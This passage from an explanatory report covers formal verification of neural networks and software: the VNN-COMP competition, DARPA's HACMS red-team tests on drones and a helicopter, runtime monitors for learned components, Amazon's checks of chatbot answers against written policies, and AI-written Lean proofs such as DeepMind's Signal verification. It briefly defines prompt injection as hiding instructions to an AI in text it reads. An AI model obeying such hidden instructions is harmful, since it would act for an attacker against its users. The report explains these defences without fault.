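The most surprising result is vibecheck's second place. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built vibecheck in two months with the coding tool Claude Code, mostly using the model Claude Opus 4.8. It solved 3,108 of the 3,373 regular problems, 56 fewer than the winner, and nobody found a mistake in its results. Agate's last place was due to a last-minute bug that spoiled the counterexamples it reported, according to its developer.

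α,β-CROWN solved 94% of the regular problems, but many of them were easy. Almost a third belong to one benchmark of tiny networks, on which both leading tools solved everything. Konstantin Kaulen entered SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, partly to expose benchmarks of this kind. It solved 46% of all the problems. On ACAS Xu, which once took days, three tools solved all 186 problems within 116 seconds each, and α,β-CROWN often needed about two seconds.

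The 2026 competition report has nine authors, six of whom also belong to teams with tools in the competition. The α,β-CROWN team proposed seven of the 24 regular benchmarks. The organizers publish the raw results and scoring scripts, which is a good safeguard against favouritism in the scoring but not in the choice of benchmarks.

The competition's time limits add up to 147.5 hours per tool, so 13 tools could use about 1,900 hours of machine time. MathWorks paid for the computing with CEA-List in 2025 and with SafeIntelligence in 2026. The organizers' research grants come from the US National Science Foundation, the German Research Foundation and American defence programmes, including one at DARPA. MathWorks also has a commercial interest, since two of the tools, NNV and CORA, require a licence for its MATLAB software. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using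 α,β-CROWN* shows customers how to run the winning verifier from MATLAB, which has been possible since the first release of 2026.

### When verifiers disagree

In one 2026 benchmark, verifiers had to determine whether two small vision transformers give an image the same label when each pixel changes by up to 1/255. ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, α,β-CROWN for 123 and vibecheck for 111. Either ACT has a remarkable new technique for transformers or some of its proofs are wrong, and the competition results aren't enough to determine which.

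No tool found a counterexample to any of ACT's answers. This is only weak evidence that those answers are correct, because the benchmark's designers had already removed the images for which a standard attack succeeds, and they warn that the benchmark may not reveal unsound tools. ACT also gave ten wrong answers elsewhere. Its full marks on this benchmark lowered every other tool's score on it, but leaving out ACT's answers wouldn't change the overall ranking.

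If NeuralSAT had answered "unknown" in the 94 cases it got wrong, it would have scored about 1,866 and finished third instead of fourth. Eight of those errors came on SoundnessBench, a set of problems with deliberately hidden counterexamples that ordinary attacks tend to miss. α,β-CROWN, whose team designed SoundnessBench, also made its only error there.

Sometimes two tools disagree and neither is clearly wrong, because most proofs are about exact real numbers but computers round. In 2025 the organizers of VNN-COMP found inputs that violated a specification on one machine and satisfied it on another. They scored the competition twice, once strictly and once allowing an error of one millionth. The looser rule accepted more counterexamples, which contradicted more proofs, so the number of answers scored as wrong rose from 62 to 495. The organizers told participants that the choice of rule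 had swapped only fifth and sixth place.

Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample's input has to meet the specification exactly. If the output misses by no more than 0.0001, the tool that found the counterexample still gets full points, but a tool that reported a proof isn't penalized, so two contradictory answers can both score. That is a sensible compromise for a competition, but someone who needs a guarantee for a real device should prove a stricter property than the device requires. In the two-neuron example, proving that y is at most 2.5 would protect a limit of 3 against any plausible rounding error.

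### Proofs that someone else can check

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it once. It is harder to check a verifier's claim that no counterexample exists, and a bug in the verifier may make that claim worthless. In the 2026 regular track, α,β-CROWN reported 1,982 such results, which the organizers could test only by seeing whether another tool found a counterexample.

Some researchers are therefore building verifiers that write out their proofs. Such a proof could contain the last column of the table of four cases, which lists the input limits to add together in each case to show that y can't exceed 2. A checker only has to confirm that the cases cover every possibility and that the sums are right. Farkas's lemma, a classical theorem, guarantees that whenever a set of linear inequalities has no solution, some such combination of them produces a contradiction. Every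 finished case of a ReLU network therefore has a short certificate, but the full proof grows with the number of cases, and a hard problem may need millions.

Omri Isac, Barrett and colleagues published a verifier that produces proofs in 2022, and the NeuralSAT group has since published its own method. Ladner and Haoze Wu, two of the competition's organizers, have worked on producing proofs by first simplifying the network. The 2025 and 2026 reports both list proofs for every "unsat" answer as a long-term goal but set no date. The need is growing because two people with an AI coding tool can now produce a competitive verifier in two months, and without checkable proofs somebody would have to audit each new verifier.

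Verifiers of this kind fit the idea of "certifiable machine learning" that Barrett, Thomas Henzinger and Sanjit Seshia set out in *Certificates in AI*. With certificates, people would no longer have to trust the verifier, but they would still have to judge whether X and Y were the right sets, and rounding would remain a problem.

### The distance to language models

The largest network in the 2026 competition is VGGNet-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The smallest version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has 124 million. GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion, about 1,270 times as many as VGGNet-16.

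The gap is larger than parameter counts suggest. Some of the VGGNet-16 problems let only a single pixel vary, so the values of most of the network's neurons barely change. Language models are transformers, and the two vision transformers on which ACT and α,β-CROWN disagreed have at most 76,000 parameters. GPT-3 has about 2.3 million times as many. The benchmark's designers also made the two vision transformers shallow and narrow and replaced a standard component to make verification easier.

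Text adds a further difficulty because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ different prompts of 20 tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that treats the model as a black box may have to try every one. The paper concludes that practical verification needs input sets with a structure the verifier can exploit, such as all strings that match a pattern.

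Researchers have begun to verify parts of language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports certified bounds on attention, the mechanism by which a transformer weighs earlier words, in the first two layers of GPT-2. The first layer takes about a second per sample. But GPT-2 has twelve layers, and a bound on attention near the input doesn't limit the model's final output.

Training a network to be easier to verify helps, but it lowers the network's accuracy. Kaulen trained image classifiers this way on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures. With changes of up to 2/255 per pixel, his standard-width network labelled 84% of the test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove the label robust for 66%. With changes of up to 8/255, the figures fell to 57% and 35%. Across six networks and 60,000 problems, 2,994 were still unsolved after 1,000 seconds each, a total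 of about 35 days of computing.

### Are small perturbations the wrong property?

A proof that a network is robust to changes of up to 1/255 in each pixel doesn't cover an attacker who puts a sticker on a road sign, or fog that confuses a camera. Researchers answer this objection mainly by proving other properties. The table gives α,β-CROWN's 2026 results on some of these properties.

| Application | What the verifier tries to prove | Parameters | Proved | Disproved | Undecided |
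|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | Rules about which turn the network advises | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Aircraft maintenance | A part's estimated remaining life stays within limits or moves in the right direction | 60,000 to 262,000 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Power grids | Predicted settings respect limits on voltage, generation and power flow | 4,000 to 680,000 | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| Drone control | A Lyapunov function certifies stability | 275 | 68 | 12 | 0 |
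| Sentence classification | Rewordings of a sentence keep its label | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |

These are much closer to what an engineer wants to know. The disproved cases are also useful, because each comes with an input that breaks the rule. A new benchmark in 2026 tested whether the aircraft networks are monotonic, meaning that an output never moves the wrong way as an input grows. Four tools found counterexamples to all 50 problems.

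Another answer is to make the perturbations more realistic. The Marabou team attached an image generator to a classifier of handwritten digits, so that X contains the sheared digits the generator can produce instead of arbitrary pixel noise. The generator acts as a small world model, and the proof doesn't cover any real-life distortion it can't produce. The drone benchmark has the same limitation, because a small network stands in for the drone's physics. Another benchmark covers camera movement, but only over distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre, far less than a robot's camera shakes.

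Researchers can also enlarge X. Some safety certificates for controllers must hold in every state the system can enter, not just near a few examples. *Differential Zonotopes* addresses global robustness, which concerns any two nearby inputs, wherever they lie. In the two-neuron network, changing each input by at most ε never changes y by more than 2ε. Calculating the limit layer by layer gives 4ε, twice the true figure. If every layer of a twelve-layer network doubled the error, the final limit would be 4,096 times too large. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* raises a related objection to forcing such limits on language models, and adds that the limits would reduce the sharp shifts of attention that some tasks need.

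The sentence benchmark is the closest to AI safety concerns. One of its two networks detects when a user asks whether she is talking to a machine, and the other deals with medical questions. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, which a small network then classifies. The designers reworded each sentence in many ways and drew the smallest box that contains the resulting points. The verifier checks every point in that box.

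The proof covers the small classifier but not the language model that produces the numbers. A new rewording could fall outside the box, where nothing has been proved, and a counterexample inside it might not correspond to any sentence. To rule out both problems, researchers would need a precise description of all the ways to ask the same question, which nobody has.

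## DARPA and other defence programmes

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US military's research agency, has spent years funding work on software that nobody can fully verify. In its best-known programme in this area, researchers proved properties of a small part of a helicopter's software and used that part to contain the rest. DARPA has since sought similar assurance for neural networks. This is harder because the network often does the safety-critical job itself, such as finding the runway.

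### How a DARPA programme works

A DARPA programme manager sets a technical goal and publishes a call for proposals. Outside teams do the work, and each programme has a fixed end. The helicopter programme, High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), aimed to protect vehicles from hackers. DARPA's briefing for bidders, *High Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS)* (2012), set out four and a half years of work in three equal phases, with five technical areas. One group of teams knew the military vehicles, two built operating systems and control software, and a fourth combined the pieces. The fifth was a red team, which would attack the original vehicles for comparison and then the improved ones at the end of each phase.

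DARPA also decided in advance that an attack would count as successful if it injected code, made sensors report false values or stopped users from completing their mission. ARIA later borrowed this arrangement of builders and attackers for its cybersecurity sprints.

DARPA programmes differ in how they test teams and whether they plan to drop any between phases. HACMS did not plan to eliminate any teams between phases, and its main test was whether professional hackers could break in. CLARA, a programme launched in 2026, sets performance targets for its teams' systems. Its second phase is an option, according to Intelligence Community News' *DARPA seeks CLARA concepts*, so DARPA can stop after the first.

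### The HACMS vehicles

*The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017), written by the programme's managers, explains why DARPA chose vehicles. In 2011 researchers took control of a car in several ways without touching it. One way was a doctored song that played normally on a PC but ran the attackers' code on the car's CD player. The brakes, steering and acceleration depended on software that an intruder could replace.

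DARPA paired vehicles that every researcher could study with military vehicles open to only a few. The aircraft were a hobbyist quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter with room for two pilots. Researchers developed their tools on the quadcopter, and Boeing's engineers then applied them to the helicopter. Other teams worked on a ground robot and autonomous trucks.

The red team first had six weeks' access to the original vehicles, their documentation and their source code, and found serious weaknesses in every vehicle. While the quadcopter was flying, the attackers told it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and took over the controls. According to a later case study, DARPA's *HACMS*, the Little Bird's engineers had believed it was immune to such attacks. The red team still reached its flight-control computer.

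Throughout the programme, the attackers could know everything about a vehicle but had no physical access to it, and everyone assumed that the hardware worked correctly. Fisher and colleagues justify the focus on remote attacks by noting that they can hit many vehicles at once.

### Walls around the camera

Both aircraft ended up with two computers. The flight computer kept the aircraft stable, while the mission computer communicated with the ground and ran extras such as a camera. *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*, by Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, describes what the teams used and how far each part was covered.

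| Component | Where it ran | Assurance |
|---|---|---|
| seL4 microkernel | Both mission computers | Proofs that the code meets its specification and keeps programs apart |
| eChronos operating system | Quadcopter's flight computer | Formally verified |
| VxWorks operating system | Helicopter's flight computer | Commercial product without a formal proof |
| Flight and communication code in Ivory, a new language | All of the quadcopter's flight control, critical parts of the helicopter | The language rules out memory errors |
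| Trusted Build, which assembles the system from a design model | Engineers' computers | Mostly unverified |
| Linux and the camera software | A sealed partition of the mission computer | None; the design assumes it may be hostile |

The most important requirement was that only genuine commands from the ground should control the aircraft. In simplified form, the argument had four steps:

1. The decryption component passes on a message only if it is authentic and well formed.
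2. The component that manages the mission acts only on messages from the decryption component.
3. The design contains no other route from the radio to the flight computer.
4. seL4 ensures that the running programs can't open another route.

A tool called AGREE handled arguments of this kind by giving each component a contract stating what the component assumes about its inputs and what it guarantees in return. AGREE used an SMT solver to check that the contracts together imply the requirement for the whole aircraft. Another tool, Resolute, traced the possible routes through the design and rebuilt the argument whenever an engineer changed the design.

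For the quadcopter, the teams proved that the software was free of memory errors and dropped every malformed or unauthenticated message. They also proved that any genuine message reaching the aircraft would eventually affect the motors. The proofs don't cover messages that never arrive, because anyone can jam a radio. Cofer and colleagues also assumed that an authorized user may give any order, even to crash the aircraft, so an attacker with stolen credentials could do the same.

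By the end of the first phase, the quadcopter had about 80,000 lines of what its builders called high-assurance code. Proving that much code fully correct would have taken about 90 person-years at the pace of the original seL4 proof, excluding the work on tools. The teams finished in 16 months, but most of the code had a much weaker guarantee than full correctness. Ivory prevents a program from writing outside its own memory, but it doesn't guarantee that the program will steer the quadcopter correctly.

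### What the red team tried

At the end of the first phase, the attackers again had six weeks and full knowledge of the design, and failed to break into the quadcopter by radio. In the second phase, Fisher and colleagues gave the attackers administrator rights inside the Linux partition, as if they had already hacked the camera. They attacked from there while the quadcopter was flying and destroyed the camera application, but all the functions needed for flight kept working.

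The Little Bird flew with the new software in the same phase, 18 months ahead of schedule, and the safety pilot noticed no difference in handling. In the last phase, the attackers played a disloyal maintenance worker and a supplier who had hidden malware in the camera. Neither could make the helicopter leave its permitted area. DARPA was confident enough to repeat the partition attack in flight with two test pilots aboard.

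DARPA concludes that the system "has yet to be successfully hacked". The red team's own final report, Draper Laboratory's *The Fracture Project* (2017), is more guarded. It praises an unprecedented level of security against many important kinds of attack, but adds that vulnerabilities remained when the programme ended. They were of three kinds:

- **Specifications that missed the point.** One aircraft violated its geofence, the boundary it was supposed to stay inside. The attackers could also make a ground vehicle crash into obstacles because its designers had modelled its braking badly.
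- **Weak communications.** DARPA had decided early on to leave many aspects of radio security out of the programme.
- **Misused tools.** Engineers who weren't experts could easily believe that a tool guaranteed more than it did.

The braking fault shows how one wrong number in a world model can make a system unsafe despite a correct proof. A vehicle moving at speed v with deceleration a needs a distance of v²/2a to stop. A robot moving at 4 m/s whose model assumes a deceleration of 4 m/s² will start braking 2 metres from an obstacle. If the real deceleration is only 2 m/s², the robot needs 4 metres to stop and will hit the obstacle at about 2.8 m/s, even though the proof that it always brakes at the calculated distance is still valid.

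The geofence breach is more awkward for the programme, because Fisher and colleagues report that the teams had proved the helicopter's geofencing software functionally correct. Draper Laboratory doesn't say which aircraft crossed its boundary. If it was the helicopter, the software must have met a specification that didn't capture what people wanted the geofence to do.

These findings are compatible with DARPA's account if "hacked" means breaking out of the camera partition or seizing the controls by radio. But an enemy could still make some of the HACMS vehicles fail, which is what matters to a commander. DARPA's statement that the hackers were "mathematically guaranteed" to stay in their partition also needs qualifying, because *Making the Software TCB Trustworthy* (2019), a set of slides by seL4's developers, lists the start-up code as still unverified and describes the models of caches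 and memory hardware as abstract.

DARPA's official programme page, *HACMS*, describes the original goal as a tool that would turn a formal specification into code, together with a machine-checkable proof that the code was functionally correct, safe and secure. The teams built code generators, but only a few components had a complete proof of that kind. The teams' main achievement was finding out how few components need one. Fisher and colleagues advise against verifying all of a system's code.

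### Assured Autonomy and learned components

HACMS dealt with software that people had written. In 2017 DARPA launched Assured Autonomy for vehicles with learned components. Route Fifty's *Self-improvement for autonomous systems* (2017) describes the programme's aim as "continual assurance". Engineers normally establish that a system is safe before they deploy it. DARPA argued that this approach assumes the system stops learning once deployed, and that existing standards were mostly written for systems with a human operator.

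DARPA (2020) explained that machine learning lacks the mathematical framework needed to guarantee correct behaviour. The programme therefore combined proofs at design time with monitoring in operation. In *Assured Learning*, Galois, one of the contractors, described plans to test and verify vehicles with learned controllers and to detect errors while the vehicles were running.

An aircraft that taxis by camera shows how the work divides between proof, monitoring and testing. Suppose that a neural network looks at each image and estimates how far the aircraft is from the centre line. Once a second, an ordinary controller corrects a fifth of the estimated distance. If x is the true distance in metres and e is the network's error, the distance a second later is

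x − 0.2(x + e) = 0.8x − 0.2e.

A proof can cover the controller. If the network's error never exceeds 2 metres and the aircraft starts within 2 metres of the line, its distance from the line one second later is at most 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 2 = 2 metres. By induction, the aircraft never strays further. The proof assumes that the network's errors are bounded and does not cover how the network reads an image.

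A run-time monitor can check whether new images still resemble those on which engineers measured the error. Xenofon Koutsoukos of Vanderbilt University describes one in *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* and evaluates it on airport images, among other data. It uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that compares each new image with a reference set. For example, with a reference set of 999 images, the monitor scores every image for strangeness and raises an alarm if no more than nine reference images are at least as strange as the new one. If the new image comes from the same source as the others, the chance of a false alarm is at most 10 in 1,000, or 1%.

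This guarantee requires no knowledge of how the network works, but it covers only false alarms, not how many dangerous images the monitor will catch. At ten images per second, a 1% rate could mean six false alarms a minute, so a practical monitor would check several images before reacting. It would still have to react quickly, because if glare suddenly shifts the network's estimate by 10 metres, an aircraft that is already 2 metres off the line could be nearly 5 metres off two seconds later.

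Engineers can only test whether the network's error stays below 2 metres on familiar images and whether the monitor detects glare, snow or a freshly painted runway. The aircraft's safety depends mostly on these two things.

Assured Autonomy was meant to leave behind tools that anyone could use. The *Assured Autonomy Tools Portal* described plans to integrate them into the software engineers use to design vehicles. Universities continue to work on monitors and verifiers for learned components, but Assured Autonomy has no public demonstration as convincing as the helicopter flights.

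### From ANSR to CLARA

DARPA's later programmes try to improve the AI itself instead of only guarding it. ANSR combines neural networks with symbolic methods, in which a program reasons with explicit facts and rules. AIQ seeks mathematical guarantees of an AI system's capabilities. These would help a buyer decide whether the system can do a job, but a capable system can still do harm. Two other programmes mainly supply tools. expMath works on AI for mathematics, and PROVERS develops proof tools for ordinary engineers, a sensible response to the misuse that Draper Laboratory found.

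CLARA is the newest of these programmes and has the most explicit targets. In *CLARA*, DARPA criticizes companies for adding reasoning software to a language model, which it considers a limited way to make the result safe. DARPA wants reasoning built into the learned parts. It published the call on 10 February 2026 and later extended the deadline to 17 April. It planned to start work on 22 June (DARPA, 2026).

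The programme's manager, Benjamin Grosof, set out the targets in a 2026 briefing for bidders, *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA)*.

| | Phase 1 (15 months) | Phase 2 (9 months) |
|---|---|---|
| Types of AI combined | At least one learned and one reasoning | At least two learned and one reasoning |
| Verification | "Fully verifiable", based on automatic proofs | The same |
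| Error rate | No worse than the best existing system | The same |
| Computing time | Polynomial when answering questions | Polynomial when answering and training |
| Training data | No target | Less than existing systems need |

Some teams develop the combined systems and others build a shared library of them. Independent evaluators write test problems for hackathons, where the teams must connect their tools. The first phase is due to end in September 2027 and the second in June 2028, so it's too early for results. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA researchers ask industry for high-assurance artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning* reports that the teams are expected to produce open-source software.

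The targets are less strict than they look. Each team helps decide which existing system counts as the best. "Polynomial" rules out exponential growth in computing time but allows growth as fast as any fixed power of the amount of knowledge. If that were the tenth power, twice as much knowledge would take 1,024 times as long.

Grosof expects much of the speed to come from structure. Describing every possible combination of 600 yes-or-no facts takes about 2⁶⁰⁰ probabilities, which is more than 10¹⁸⁰. If the facts fall into 60 independent groups of ten, it takes only 60 × 2¹⁰, or 61,440. The smaller number is only enough if the groups really are independent. Suppose two suppliers each have a 1% chance of failing. The chance that both fail is 1 in 10,000 if they are independent, but it could be as high as 1 in 100 if they depend on the same port. A proof that assumes independence would not reveal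 that the assumption was wrong.

Grosof's evidence that such reasoning works in practice includes a pilot project on a US banking regulation. It was about a thousand times faster than the existing process and produced roughly a hundredth of the false alarms, but the existing process was essentially manual, and Grosof led the project himself. Banking rules are also already written down, so they suit logical software much better than camera images do.

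The same difficulty affects the programme's military examples. Grosof mentions a rule against targeting anything too close to a school bus. A proof could show that the software applied the rule to every bus recorded in its facts. But if a neural network mistook a bus for a lorry, the bus would be missing from those facts and the proof would still hold. Training the network and the rules together may help. DeepProbLog, one of Grosof's examples, does this with probabilistic rules, so that errors in the final answer also correct the network. This could make recognition more accurate, but it wouldn't prove that the network recognizes every bus.

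CLARA could still be useful, because an officer who can see which facts and rules led to a recommendation is more likely to notice that a bus is missing. But "fully verifiable" describes the reasoning from those facts to the answer, and many of the worst errors will probably occur before that reasoning begins.

### What aviation regulators accept

Aviation authorities already accept proof as part of the evidence for ordinary software. The clearest example is CompCert's qualification for a flight computer on the ATR 42/72. CompCert was also one of the two verified systems that had persuaded DARPA to fund HACMS. Fisher and colleagues hoped developers could spend some of the money that now goes to aviation certification on proofs instead, and perhaps save some of it.

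Acceptance of the helicopter itself was more limited. In February 2017 the Little Bird flew its course in Arizona fully autonomously, and the safety pilot never touched the controls, but *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* notes that the US Federal Aviation Administration required the pilot to be on board.

Proofs about learned components are further from acceptance. In the taxiing example, a regulator could accept the proof about the controller under much the same principles as other flight software. But it would also need evidence that the camera's error stays below 2 metres in bad weather and at unfamiliar airports, and no programme has shown how to prove that.

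### Which tools survived

Of the software used in HACMS, seL4 has done best since the programme ended in 2017. It has its own foundation, and several defence forces use a secure communication device based on it, according to UNSW, the Australian university where seL4's developers work. DARPA has applied HACMS tools to satellites and self-driving convoy trucks. In 2021, it took the quadcopter to the hacker convention DEF CON and invited people to steal it. Nobody succeeded, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 is used across a wide range of sectors*.

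seL4 and CompCert existed before HACMS, and other funders had paid for the original proofs. DARPA gave seL4 a famous demonstration and a way to retrofit old systems, which probably helped it find users. The tools that teams created for the programme, such as Ivory and eChronos, have had much less lasting influence. The quadcopter's code is open source, but its developers at Trustworthy Systems now keep the project page only as an archive.

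Fisher and her co-managers had hoped that the military would start requiring proofs when it bought equipment. Companies would then have learned to supply them, and could have applied the same skills to insulin pumps and pacemakers. That would have created a market for the tools after DARPA's money ran out. Congress did take notice of HACMS, but Fisher reports in *DARPA's HACMS Program* that the resulting clause in a defence authorization act only directed the Pentagon to study the programme's methods.

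## Companies that sell formal verification of software and AI outputs

The market that DARPA's managers hoped for has begun to form, mostly because language models now write answers and code faster than people can check them. Companies sell two kinds of product. The first checks what an AI tells a customer against written rules, such as a shop's refund policy, and has to translate each new answer into logic within seconds. The second is a program or a piece of mathematics that comes with a machine-checkable proof, and experts can spend weeks deciding exactly what to prove.

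### Checking an answer against the rules

Amazon sells the best-known product of the first kind, Automated Reasoning checks, through Bedrock, its service for building AI applications. It made the checks generally available in August 2025. A shop could use them to supervise a chatbot that answers questions about refunds:

1. The shop uploads its policy. A language model turns the text into variables and logical rules, which an employee can read, test and correct.
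2. When the chatbot answers a customer, language models translate the exchange into the same variables. They separate the premises, such as what the customer has bought, from the claims the chatbot makes.
3. A solver works out whether the claims follow from the rules and the premises.
4. The shop's software receives the result and sends the answer, has the chatbot rewrite it, or asks the customer for more information.

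Suppose a refund is due if the item is unopened and the customer returns it within 30 days, or if it is faulty. As a logical rule:

refund ↔ (not opened and days ≤ 30) or faulty

The symbol ↔ means that each side is true exactly when the other is. The chatbot writes, "You can return your opened item after ten days." The premises are that the item is opened and that ten days have passed, and the claim is that a refund is due. The solver first searches for a case in which the rule and premises hold and the claim is true, then for one in which they hold but the claim is false.

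| The chatbot's answer | Can it be true? | Can it be false? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You can return your unopened item after ten days." | Yes | No | Proved |
| "You can return your opened item after ten days." | Yes, if it is faulty | Yes, if it isn't | Neither |
| "You can return your opened item after ten days, even though it works perfectly." | No | Yes | Refuted |

Amazon calls the middle result "satisfiable". It is useful because the solver has identified which fact is missing, so the chatbot can ask whether anything is wrong with the item.

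### Where the translation goes wrong

The solver itself very rarely makes a mistake. The errors come from the language models that translate the policy and the answers, and even this small example leaves room for several:

- The policy states that a refund is due *if* certain conditions hold. A literal translation would make the rule run in one direction only, so it would specify when a refund is due but never when it isn't. The solver could then never refute a promise of a refund, including the one in the last row of the table.
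- "After ten days" can mean on the tenth day or at any time from then on. On the second reading, the first answer in the table also covers day 40, and the solver can no longer prove it.
- A customer who writes that "the zip sticks a bit" may or may not have a faulty item. The solver works with whatever the translator decides.
- If the chatbot adds that the shop will pay for postage and the policy has no variable for postage, the solver never sees that promise.

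Amazon's main defence is to translate the same text several times and compare the results. If they differ too much, the system flags the text as ambiguous. This catches occasional slips, but not a misreading that every translation shares. Amazon also warns that the checks don't protect against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to the AI in the text it reads, so a business needs separate filters for that.

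Amazon advertises "up to 99% verification accuracy", which buyers could mistake for the share of chatbot answers that will be right. In the research behind the product, Sam Bayless and colleagues at Amazon reported in 2025 that their method exceeded 99% soundness on their benchmarks, meaning that it very rarely calls a statement valid when the statement doesn't follow from the policy. If a chatbot gives 10,000 answers, 500 of them wrong, and the method marks 1% of the wrong ones as valid, customers will receive five wrong answers marked as valid.

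That would be a good result for most shops. But a checker that never called any answer valid would have perfect soundness, so the buyer also needs to know how many correct answers the system confirms. An average over Amazon's benchmarks also may not hold for a particular shop's policy, which could be much vaguer.

Imandra, a smaller company that started by analysing the trading rules of financial exchanges, sells a reasoning engine that AI assistants can use. It also translates program code into logic, which is easier than translating a refund policy because code is less ambiguous.

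### Companies that sell proofs

Most of the newer companies work on verifying AI outputs and use Lean. Harmonic raised $120 million in November 2025 at a valuation of $1.45 billion, and Axiom started the same year with $64 million. Theorem, which concentrates on software, announced a first round of $6 million in January 2026. Math, Inc.'s founder, Christian Szegedy, co-wrote the guaranteed-safe AI paper. Galois, an older firm, gets most of its income from research contracts, many of them with the US government.

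| Company | Main product | Work that outsiders can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Harmonic | Aristotle, an AI that writes Lean proofs | Proofs for five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad |
| Axiom | AxiomProver, a similar system | Proofs for all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam competition for undergraduates, some finished after the time limit |
| Math, Inc. | Gauss, which translates existing mathematics into Lean | A proof of the strong prime number theorem, completed in three weeks |
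| Theorem | AI tools that check code against a specification | A founder's earlier work on Fiat Cryptography, which generates verified code used in web browsers |
| Logical Intelligence | Aleph, an AI that writes Lean proofs | Contributions to ArkLib, a public library for cryptography |
| Galois | Verification projects for particular clients | Open-source tools for checking cryptographic code |

Most of these results are in mathematics, where the statements are short and familiar. A customer's program rarely comes with such a statement.

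Cryptography is an exception, since much of it has a precise mathematical definition. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026) describes how Runtime Verification, which also sells verification, used both Aristotle and Aleph on a project for the Ethereum Foundation. The foundation supports a blockchain on which people hold and transfer money. The project covers zero-knowledge virtual machines, which run a program and produce a short cryptographic proof that they ran it correctly, so nobody else has to rerun it.

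Runtime Verification's engineers first translate the Rust code into Lean with a tool such as Aeneas. They take the mathematical definitions from two existing libraries, one of them ArkLib, and the AI provers then try to show that the code matches those definitions. The company's *From Rust Source Code to Mathematical Proof* warns that a bug in one step, FRI folding, would silently invalidate every proof such a machine produces.

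Folding replaces a polynomial with one half as long. Take

f(x) = 3 + 5x + 2x² + 4x³.

The even powers have the coefficients 3 and 2, and the odd powers have 5 and 4. Folding multiplies the second pair by a random number, say 10, and adds it to the first, which gives 53 + 42y, where y stands for x². The code doesn't see the coefficients. It has only the values of f at x and −x, and calculates

(f(x) + f(−x))/2 + 10 × (f(x) − f(−x))/(2x).

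At x = 1 the two values are 14 and −4, so the result is 5 + 90 = 95, which agrees with 53 + 42. If a programmer swapped the two values in the second term, the result would be −85. A test would catch that mistake, but a proof has to show that the code is correct for every polynomial, every permitted x and every random number. The proof also has to use the finite arithmetic of cryptography, in which numbers wrap around.

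Klaus and colleagues write that AI output "cannot compromise soundness" because the kernel checks every proof. This is close enough to true for ordinary mistakes by the AI provers, but too strong in general, since an AI helped produce the false Collatz proof that Lean accepted in July. The buyer also has to trust the translation from Rust.

Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* reports that the company's work for ArkLib comes to 27 proposed changes and more than 12,000 lines of proof. ArkLib is public, so anyone can inspect this work. The page also reports a benchmark score of 100%, compared with 96.8% for Harmonic's Aristotle. A buyer learns little from two scores this high about which product would work better on her own code, so she would be better off trying both.

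### Google DeepMind and the Signal protocol

The largest demonstration on real software came from Google DeepMind, which has not announced a verification product. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) announced on 10 November 2026 that the company's AI agents had verified the core cryptography behind the Signal messaging app. The verification took four weeks and used AlphaProof Code, a new system in which several AI models share the work with human experts.

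One of Signal's promises is to limit the damage if somebody briefly gets into a phone. In simplified form, each message has its own key, and the phone calculates the next key from the current one with a function H that nobody can run backwards:

k(n + 1) = H(k(n))

An attacker who copies key 50 can calculate keys 51 and 52 but can't recover key 49, so earlier messages stay secret. To protect later messages as well, the two phones regularly mix in a fresh secret that the attacker doesn't have. This works only once he has lost access to the phone.

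Code can follow this design and still fail. If the program forgets to erase key 49 from memory, the attacker can copy that too. DeepMind therefore wanted proofs about the compiled program as well as the design. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* and ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) describe the main stages:

1. Agents wrote Lean definitions of what an Arm processor's instructions do and how memory, system calls and Linux processes behave.
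2. Experts and AI models turned Signal's security goals into formal specifications. Human experts reviewed every one.
3. Agents wrote about 1.2 million lines of Lean on the mathematical reasoning behind the protocol.
4. They wrote another 5.3 million lines to connect the specifications to the instructions in Signal's compiled library, libsignal.
5. Agents audited the result and marked about 1% of the codebase for people to review.

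(A summary attached to DeepMind's post gives the total as over three million lines, but the text, as quoted by Schneier (2026), in *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI*, gives over six million.)

The theorems cover the PQXDH protocol, which two people use to set up a conversation, and the Triple Ratchet, which keeps changing their keys. Libnanews' *Signal* reports that the proofs rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and machine descriptions that people have to trust. The kernel checks the proofs, so nobody needs to read the six million lines that a reader of Schneier's blog asked about, but somebody does need to read those 26,000. By the same reader's estimate of about 10,000 lines per paperback, they would fill between two and three paperbacks, though they are much harder to read.

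Signal Shot depends on both Aeneas and the compiler being correct. DeepMind's proof avoids both dependencies because it works from the compiled program, but it depends on the new description of the processor being correct.

The proof covers only one compiled program, built for Linux on an Arm processor. Phones run other builds inside the Android and iOS apps, so ETV Bharat's phrase "the exact code running on devices" overstates the result. Each new release of the library changes the compiled program, so someone has to repair the proof or run the agents again. Google won't disclose what the project cost, according to Infobae's *Google DeepMind usó IA para verificar matemáticamente la seguridad del cifrado* (2026), so it is unclear how often Signal could afford to do this.

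### What the Signal proof leaves out

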